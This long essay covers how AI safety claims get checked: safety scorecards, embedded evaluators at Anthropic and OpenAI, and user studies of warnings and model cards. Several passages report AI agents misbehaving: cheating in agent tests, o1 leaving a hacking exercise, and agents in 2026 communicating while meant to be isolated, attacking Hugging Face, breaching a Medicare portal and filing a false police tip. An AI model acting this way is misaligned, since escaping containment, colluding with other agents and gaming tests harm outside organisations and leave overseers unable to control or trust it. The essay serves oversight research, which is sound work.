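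Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. Its customers decide how to adapt a model and can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to some tests of behaviour. Artificial Analysis, for instance, tests open models without any separate safety filters but tests closed models through the developer's own service. An attacker would also skip the filters, so the comparison is realistic for misuse, but a bank that adds its own filters may have a safer system than the score suggests. The objection does not explain most of Mistral's Fs. The company signed a commitment in 2024 to publish a safety framework and still hasn't published one, though it could do so while releasing weights.

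Another concern is that some graders have commercial ties to model developers. Gray Swan sells security testing to the leading developers, according to its page *Research-First AI Security*. According to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, its co-founder Zico Kolter is on the board of OpenAI, whose model has the lowest cheating rate. Anthropic's similarly good results make simple favouritism less likely. Outsiders should still repeat the tests, but they can't easily do so because Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which release models themselves. These partners may know which harms worry customers most, but they also have an interest in which risks the index leaves out.

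### What companies tell the graders

The Future of Life Institute sent all nine companies a 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and they took the top five places. Replying is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators, but its direct effect must be small. If the experts weighted the ten equally, a reply could add at most about 0.07 points to the overall score.

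As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the answers probably helped more by supplying unpublished evidence. Companies with more to show may also have been more willing to reply.

A company can also lose marks for a candid answer. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely before outside testers finished their work on it, and the experts criticised the company for this. A company that ignored the survey made no such admission. The Future of Life Institute could not independently check the companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were true.

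### Tuning to the test

Once a scorecard matters, companies have a reason to improve the score rather than what it is supposed to measure. Public benchmarks are the most vulnerable to this. Readers can't tell from Alibaba's 0.98 alone whether Qwen is very safe, Alibaba tuned it to well-known benchmarks, or some of both. Gray Swan's private test items make such tuning harder.

Companies can also change their documents to raise their grades. The web version of the index lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. If the company follows the policy, employees benefit, which is how the Future of Life Institute hopes the index will work. But a company can also publish a good policy and ignore it. The experts found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their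 policies. The institute sensibly considered each company's record alongside its documents, but this helps only when misconduct becomes public.

### Why a rough ranking is still useful

These problems mean that the difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful and the order of the middle companies is uncertain, but they could not plausibly close the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33. Similarly, changing a few scenarios in the agent tests could reorder the models that cheat in about 1% of runs, but would not bring a model that cheats in 63% of runs down to that level.

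Results are also more convincing when scorecards with different methods agree. OpenAI and Anthropic did best in the institute's index, withstood FAR.AI's attacks and had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. xAI failed the index, and its Grok 4.5 was among the models that FAR.AI broke cheaply. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst, which fits the low grades of Mistral and DeepSeek. The scorecards don't always agree, as Alibaba's results show, and some of their agreement may reflect how much the leading companies can spend on safety.

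Asking every company the same questions also shows what the whole industry lacks. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run an experiment on how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and hardly any had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Four had published no safety framework, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Readers can use these findings without accepting any of the grades, and customers or regulators can ask the companies to explain the gaps.

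## Who checks that a disclosure is true?

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, objects to relying on transparency because people who see how a system works may not understand it, and those who do may still have no power over it. A company can bury an important fact in a mass of documents. It can also publish code to people who can't tell what the program will do, and the program may have changed by the time they work it out. The paper calls on critics to look beyond the program to the people and organisations around it.

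Their objection applies to system cards. OpenAI states in the GPT-6 Astra card that it monitors all use of the model with tools, but readers cannot observe the monitoring or order OpenAI to improve it. To check such a claim, an outsider needs access to the evidence behind it and enough independence to publish an unwelcome answer.

| Form of checking | What the outsider can use | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
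|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the published document | The text | Gaps, contradictions, weak reasoning | False figures, unreported tests |
| Testing through the public interface | The released model with its safeguards | Scores that nobody can reproduce, safeguards that fail | Anything that happened before release |
| Testing before release | An early copy of the model | Dangerous abilities the developer underestimated | How staff use and control the model |
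| Working inside the company | Internal models, records and staff | Claims that don't match the company's own data | Whatever the company withholds |

### What reading alone can find

OpenAI published a technical report and system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Jack Gallifant and colleagues reviewed them in *PLOS Digital Health* (2024), much as they would a scientific manuscript. The team included specialists in AI, law, public health and bioethics, and was particularly interested in medical uses.

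The reviewers praised the effort behind the system card but found too little about the training data and process to judge what biases the model might have learned. OpenAI also gave no adequate estimates of uncertainty, which a doctor would need before relying on an answer, and said little about privacy and intellectual property.

All of these are omissions, which a careful reader can find without the company's help. A false figure is much harder to spot. For instance, a reader could not have told from the text of the Astra card that its health scores were wrong. Reviewers of an ordinary manuscript can also ask for missing data and recommend rejection if they don't get it, but people had been using GPT-4 for most of a year by the time this review appeared.

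### Testing from outside

Anyone who can use a released model can rerun some of the developer's tests on it. SecureBio did this with o3 and found an improvement in virology that OpenAI's own figures had hidden. But outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks, because they don't have the tasks.

Some outside groups get access earlier. OpenAI has supported independent tests on early copies of its models since GPT-4. Outside tests of GPT-5 covered deception, long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things. These groups use their own methods, so they can find problems the company's staff did not think to look for. The company still has considerable influence over when they test and what they may examine and publish.

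### Four levels of assurance

A reader who learns only that an outside group "reviewed" a model cannot tell how much the group saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would make this clear.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mainly assess one system | The best existing practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
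| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at the company as a whole | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Since nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, even the best current check depends partly on the company's honesty.

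This proposal is based on financial auditing, in which investors trust an accountant to read a company's bank statements for them. Brundage and colleagues would have AI auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as one already does for accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. Auditors would also attach conditions to each finding, which would lapse when those conditions no longer held, because a new version of a model can make a recent audit misleading.

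Such an audit would cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and who makes safety decisions. This is close to what Ananny and Crawford wanted. Several of the paper's many contributors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would benefit if companies had to accept more of it. That is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend, but the levels are still useful.

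### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In summer 2026, agents from several developers got into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents are a good test of disclosure because outsiders can compare what the developers had published beforehand with what happened.

In September 2024, OpenAI described in its system card for o1 how the model, given a broken hacking exercise, had gone outside the exercise to get the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but acknowledged that it had elements of power-seeking. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release. A careful reader could therefore have known that an agent might leave a test environment. But the reader could not have learned from a description of one past test whether OpenAI's test environments were secure in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

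If California's allegation is right, Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. METR's investigation then established that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. No earlier document had reported either fact.

Other organisations waited months to be notified. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from Information Age, reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June but the government was not told until September. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The tip did little harm because the site had marked it as spam, but a company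 could take as long to notice a more serious action.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Evaluators run agents too, so they had to check their own records. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial search of its past evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone.

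OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing incidents that the law mostly did not require them to report. But they can announce only the incidents that somebody noticed. The earlier documents described the risk in general terms and included almost no information about whether the company would detect it.

Testing a finished model would not have helped either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually test the final version of a model, whereas the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer that service, but its point about timing is correct.

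### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

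METR had been checking Anthropic's reports for months by then, with less access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. A survey of staff was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. This result is much more useful than a pass or a fail because it separates whether a claim is true from whether the company has shown it to be true.

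An evaluator with access to confidential documents can also compare a company's public and internal accounts. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

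The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers would probably have taken it to mean comfortably below two, and nobody could have corrected that impression from the public text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, and adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

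METR's main study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had a serious limitation. It opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

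An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was done on formally worse terms because Anthropic could have vetoed it, yet Anthropic did not redact a word. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team saw much more that Anthropic wanted to protect. An evaluator with deeper access can reach better conclusions but may be able to publish a smaller share of its reasons.

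### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
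|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people with access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject of the work | Risk, including how fast AI is speeding up research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Any non-public information | Confidential information; what staff say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way | Non-public information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
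| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

Under the terms that Apollo and Transluce describe, OpenAI has no general veto, but some of its rights come close to one. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model and cannot publish any results about it. The Hugging Face incident began during internal testing, so this restriction covers the stage of development where readers most need outside evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's assurance that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is valuable, but OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove confidential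 evidence for such a finding.

OpenAI can also ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time because attackers can exploit a published flaw. A delay makes less sense for a finding that attackers cannot use, such as a badly designed alignment test. It can also outlast the model's use, since OpenAI replaces its models every few months.

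Critics told NPR that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

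The restriction on conversations matters because evaluators can interview only a few people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic over 11 weeks. If one employee in 100 knew about a hidden problem, 15 interviews with randomly chosen staff would have only a 14% chance of reaching one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Evaluators therefore depend on worried employees coming to them, and employees are less likely to do so if the company will hear about it.

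METR's work at OpenAI shows what even limited access can achieve. METR will search the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Suppose the monitors had flagged 80 incidents and METR, searching separately, found 50, including 40 of those 80. The monitors would have caught 80% of the incidents METR found. If they caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total, and both searches missed about ten. The real number would probably be higher, because a well-hidden incident is likely to escape both searches. Even so, the Astra card lacks an estimate of this kind, and OpenAI could not produce a convincing one alone.

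### How independent are the evaluators?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and quotes METR's admission that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

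Money is less of a problem. METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computation. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

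METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it suggested that the company had passed a warning threshold and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. But Gyges is right that METR can embarrass Anthropic but has no authority to compel it to do anything, which is also Ananny and Crawford's point about power. Compelling a company takes a law, such as the EU's AI Act or the audit requirement in Illinois.

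### What should stay secret, and from whom?

Some of what evaluators see could help attackers, and some is private. Usage records contain private conversations, and Slack messages contain the personal affairs of employees who never agreed to an investigation.

Trade-secret redactions are harder to judge. Anthropic justified its redactions partly on safety grounds, because information that speeds up its competitors could also speed up a dangerous race. But they also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

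Sharing secrets with evaluators creates a risk, because every organisation that holds them is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in spring 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and others later probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

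The usual compromise is to give trusted bodies more information than the public gets. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while publishing a redacted version. Transluce will similarly give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential facts. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which of those facts could appear in the public report.

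A board committee can act on what it reads, so this arrangement partly solves the problem of power, but it does much less for public understanding. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Cotra works at METR, so this is partly an argument for limiting trust in Cotra's own employer. If evaluators publish only conclusions, outsiders cannot tell a thorough evaluator from a lenient one, and companies can safely hire the lenient one. Scientists outside the industry also cannot interpret the evidence themselves, and competitors cannot copy a safety method that works.

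Cotra also doubts that there is much to verify yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test it described. But whether the result means the model is safe is still a scientific question, which scientists usually settle by arguing over shared evidence. METR's work at Anthropic supports this point, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

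Full publication is unrealistic, but companies and evaluators can reduce the problems secrecy causes. METR's table of missing evidence at least lets readers see where its argument depends on trust. An evaluator can also check the redactions. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for each kind of redaction. Disclosure can also be delayed, since many commercial secrets lose their value quickly in an industry that replaces its best models every few months. Anthropic could agree to release the evidence behind METR's November findings after a year or two. By then it would not help competitors much, but other researchers could still check whether METR had read it correctly.

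## Do warnings and risk summaries change what readers think and do?

Even if evaluators have confirmed every figure in a system card, it protects people only if someone reads it and acts on it. Readers may overlook a message, misunderstand it, understand it but keep their opinion of the system, or change their opinion but behave as before. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain could read a warning that it can make mistakes, trust it a little less and still not call a doctor.

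*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they need a task in which the chatbot is sometimes wrong, so they can see who follows it anyway. The two are connected. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. This is only a correlation, so a message that lowers trust won't necessarily make people harder to mislead.

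### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings change what people think and do in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people each talked to GPT-4o about a real dispute from their own life, such as one about having excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

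They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the chat window. The first had no label, and the second had a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". The third warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth repeated that warning and added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on screen for the whole conversation.

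The basic banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. It resembles the notice that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires, so the result gives legislators reason to doubt that such notices protect people from bad advice. Participants probably already knew they were talking to a machine, and so learned nothing new from the banner.

The two explicit warnings changed opinions. The table shows each difference from the group with no label, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

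| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

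Even the largest of these effects is small. If you picked at random one person who saw the warning about flattery and one who saw no label, the first would report less moral trust about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

None of the labels reliably changed whether people thought they had been in the right or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection, because they change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence.

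The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for willingness to repair the relationship than for the belief that one had been in the right. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The harsher warning almost certainly did not improve willingness to repair the relationship by that much, since the interval ends at 0.09. But for the belief that one had been in the right, the intervals for both explicit warnings include reductions of about 0.2, so a small but useful effect remains possible. The estimates for this belief, −0.08 and −0.09, are also close to the −0.11 for objectivity, which counted as a real effect.

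The experiment has other limits. Everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, so the researchers had to rely on earlier experiments to estimate how much the flattery had influenced them. They asked people what they should do about the dispute but did not check who later apologised. They also used only one model, instructed to flatter, in one kind of conversation. Warnings about factual mistakes could work better, because users can look up a fact such as a drug dose more easily than they can check advice about a personal dispute. However, Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study of political discussions in which labels also failed to prevent overconfidence.

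The researchers suggest that a warning affects what people think of a chatbot when they stop to consider it, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. This fits the data, because none of the labels reduced that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users but assume that only others fall for it.

The explicit warnings could still reduce how much bad advice people get, because people who saw them said they were less likely to use the chatbot again. But this was only a stated intention, and people often go back to things they said they would give up.

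### Reminders to check the answer

A more common kind of notice reminds users that the chatbot can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a version of this notice on 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong half the time. For some people, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem.

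A good warning should make people reject a chatbot's bad advice without also making them reject its good advice. Suppose 100 people receive good advice and 70 follow it, while another 100 receive bad advice and 50 follow it. That makes 120 good decisions, because 70 people followed good advice and 50 rejected bad advice. If a warning makes 20 fewer people in each group follow the advice, the total is still 120. People rely on the chatbot less, but they are no better at telling when it is right.

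Bo and colleagues found roughly this pattern for most of the measures they tried. The reminder did better on the logic questions, where it helped people both reject bad advice and accept good advice, but it had no such benefit with the beans. Even on the logic questions, people who saw the reminder did not score significantly higher than those who saw the plain advice. Across all groups, 36% of the answers were right before the advice and 46% after it. If people had always known whether to trust themselves or the model, they could have reached 62%.

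This is encouraging but weak evidence for a measure that is very easy to implement. Each person saw the reminder only a few times in a session of about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that appears under every answer, and the experiment was too short to test this.

Asking people whether a notice affected them is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people, who rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.26 for texts with a banner at the top and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. The survey found no significant effect of disclaimer placement, but the similar rating for texts without a disclaimer suggests that the question could hardly have detected one.

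### Explanations, sources and contradictions

People rely less on a wrong answer when the answer itself gives them a reason to doubt it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented assistant answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

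| What came with the answer | People agreed with a correct answer | People agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare correct ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. But with sources alone, about two-thirds of people still accepted the wrong answer, and adding an explanation undid most of the sources' benefit.

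Whether a developer should show sources alone or add explanations depends on how accurate the model is. If people reacted to a more accurate assistant as they did to Theta, the two designs would do equally well with an assistant that was right about 57% of the time. With one that was right 90% of the time, people would get 69% of questions right with sources alone and 74% with sources and explanations. The explanations would make people more likely to believe wrong answers, but there would be fewer of them. A developer might still prefer sources alone for medical questions, where a single wrong answer can do serious harm.

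People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (70%) than when they were consistent (83%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so some of the difference in agreement could be due to the three questions involved.

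Of the 308 participants in the experiment, 189 never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Careful people probably click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people talked through their thinking while a researcher watched, and they clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the experiment. Studies in which people know they are being watched may therefore overstate how often ordinary users check sources.

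Kim and colleagues used real and mostly accurate sources. Fake or irrelevant ones could make matters worse, since most people would notice the links without discovering that they were useless. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

### Answers that admit uncertainty

A model can also word its answers to show how likely they are to be right. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional search engine. They report in *I'm Not Sure, But…* that when answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people were less likely to agree with them and more likely to get the question right. Ordinary users need this kind of result most, because it concerns health and measures more than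 their opinion of the system.

The wording an answer uses to express confidence strongly affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". The results are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the difference between 4% and 92% is far too large to be chance.

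Phrases such as "I'm not sure" help only if the model is wrong more often when it uses them. A model that opened every answer this way would lead people to ignore its correct answers too.

More detailed signals of uncertainty have had mixed results. Bo and colleagues highlighted in red or pink the words to which GPT-4o had assigned the lowest probability. Of the three measures they tested, this had the least effect on reliance, and it made people think less of the advice. One difficulty is that a model may divide probability between two words that mean the same thing, so a highlighted word does not necessarily mark a doubtful fact.

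*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at spotting errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on these markings instead of checking for themselves.

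### Short summaries for professional readers

Short documents also help compliance officers and engineers, who have more time to read than someone asking a chatbot for personal advice. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a card that visually summarises an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report on the same system. The card shows each type of risk next to the measures that reduce it, along with the data the system collects and a contact for complaints.

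The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public. Each read about two invented systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. A card described one system and a report described the other. The participants then wrote an email arguing for or against each system, and two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

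| Readers | Average score with report | Average score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

People wrote better emails in less time with the card, and the improvement of more than a point is large on a five-point scale. This is better evidence than a survey of preferences because the participants had to use what they had read. But emails scored higher if they discussed risks and ways to reduce them, and the card set these out side by side. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a layout that happened to match the marking scheme. The scores also measured how well people argued for a decision, not whether the decision was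 wise.

Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues don't want it to replace the full report. A QR code on the card links to the report, so readers can start with the summary and look up the details. The systems in the experiment were much easier to summarise than a language model, which can do thousands of things.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) proposes "nutrition labels" for language models, partly because parents, teachers and doctors are unlikely to read technical documents. The labels summarise how models treat simulated teenagers and adults in conversations about topics such as health, learning and relationships. Ten leading models avoided the harms being tested in only 53% of evaluations. A parent could understand that number much faster than a system card, but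 would also need to know how serious the harms were before choosing a different chatbot.

Ordinary model cards suit engineers better than other readers, according to interviews conducted for the interactive model card, which lets readers test a model with their own examples. All ten experts doubted that an analyst without special training would understand a standard card or know what to do with it. One expert first thought a model worked well for a particular group, then noticed how few examples the result was based on. Even an expert overlooked this at first, so most readers will need a card that states when a result is based on few examples.

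Crisan and colleagues then showed a working version to 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of too much information. These opinions come from paid, hour-long interviews, and people tend to be polite about a prototype when its designers ask the questions. The researchers did not check whether the analysts later chose better models at work.

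### What people ask about models

The questions people post online give a better idea of what they want to know. For *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer collected 11,278 Hugging Face discussions in which someone had asked about a model. Nearly a third had received no reply. They then checked a random sample containing 419 questions and found that a standard model card had a place for the answers to 178 of them (42.5%).

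This estimates what a complete card could answer, but doesn't test whether people would find the answer. People asked 22 of the questions when the card already contained the answer. The sample also leaves out everyone who found what they needed in a card and never posted a question, so it cannot be used to measure how often cards fail.

About half of the 178 questions concerned basic details of the model, such as its licence and how it was trained, while 13 concerned test results and none belonged under ethical considerations or caveats. Among the questions that did not fit the template, 82 were about how to use the model and 19 about the hardware it needed. These readers mostly wanted to get the model running. Few people seem to go looking for warnings, so a developer who wants readers to see one would do well to put it next to the installation instructions.

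### Do model cards attract users?

Liang and colleagues tested whether better documentation affects how many people download a model. They picked 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation, and one of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote a detailed model card for each. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged just under 600 words. The team compared how downloads changed from the three weeks before the cards were added to the three weeks after, using 92 similar models whose cards they left alone as a control group.

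The researchers published the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. Average weekly downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (confidence interval about 11% to 48%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for their comparison group, so the new cards made no visible difference in that batch.

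Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the later batch also included Thanksgiving, and the holiday should have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, the difference between the batches may be chance. The experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users.

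A rise in downloads is not evidence that model cards make anyone safer. It could mean that more people found a model suited to their needs, or that a professional-looking page made them trust the model without reading about its limits. An honest card should sometimes reduce downloads. If a card showed that a customer-support model got one in five Vietnamese questions wrong, a shop with Vietnamese customers ought to choose another model, but that choice would count as a failure in this experiment. To measure safety, researchers would have to find out what people did with the models after downloading them.

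### Which messages change behaviour?

Most of the messages that helped people reject wrong answers were about the specific answer they were reading. A contradiction, a conflicting source or an "I'm not sure" gives the reader a reason to doubt that particular answer. A permanent banner cannot do this, because it is the same whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar finding about social media, where fact-checkers' warnings on individual false claims reduced how many people believed and shared them.

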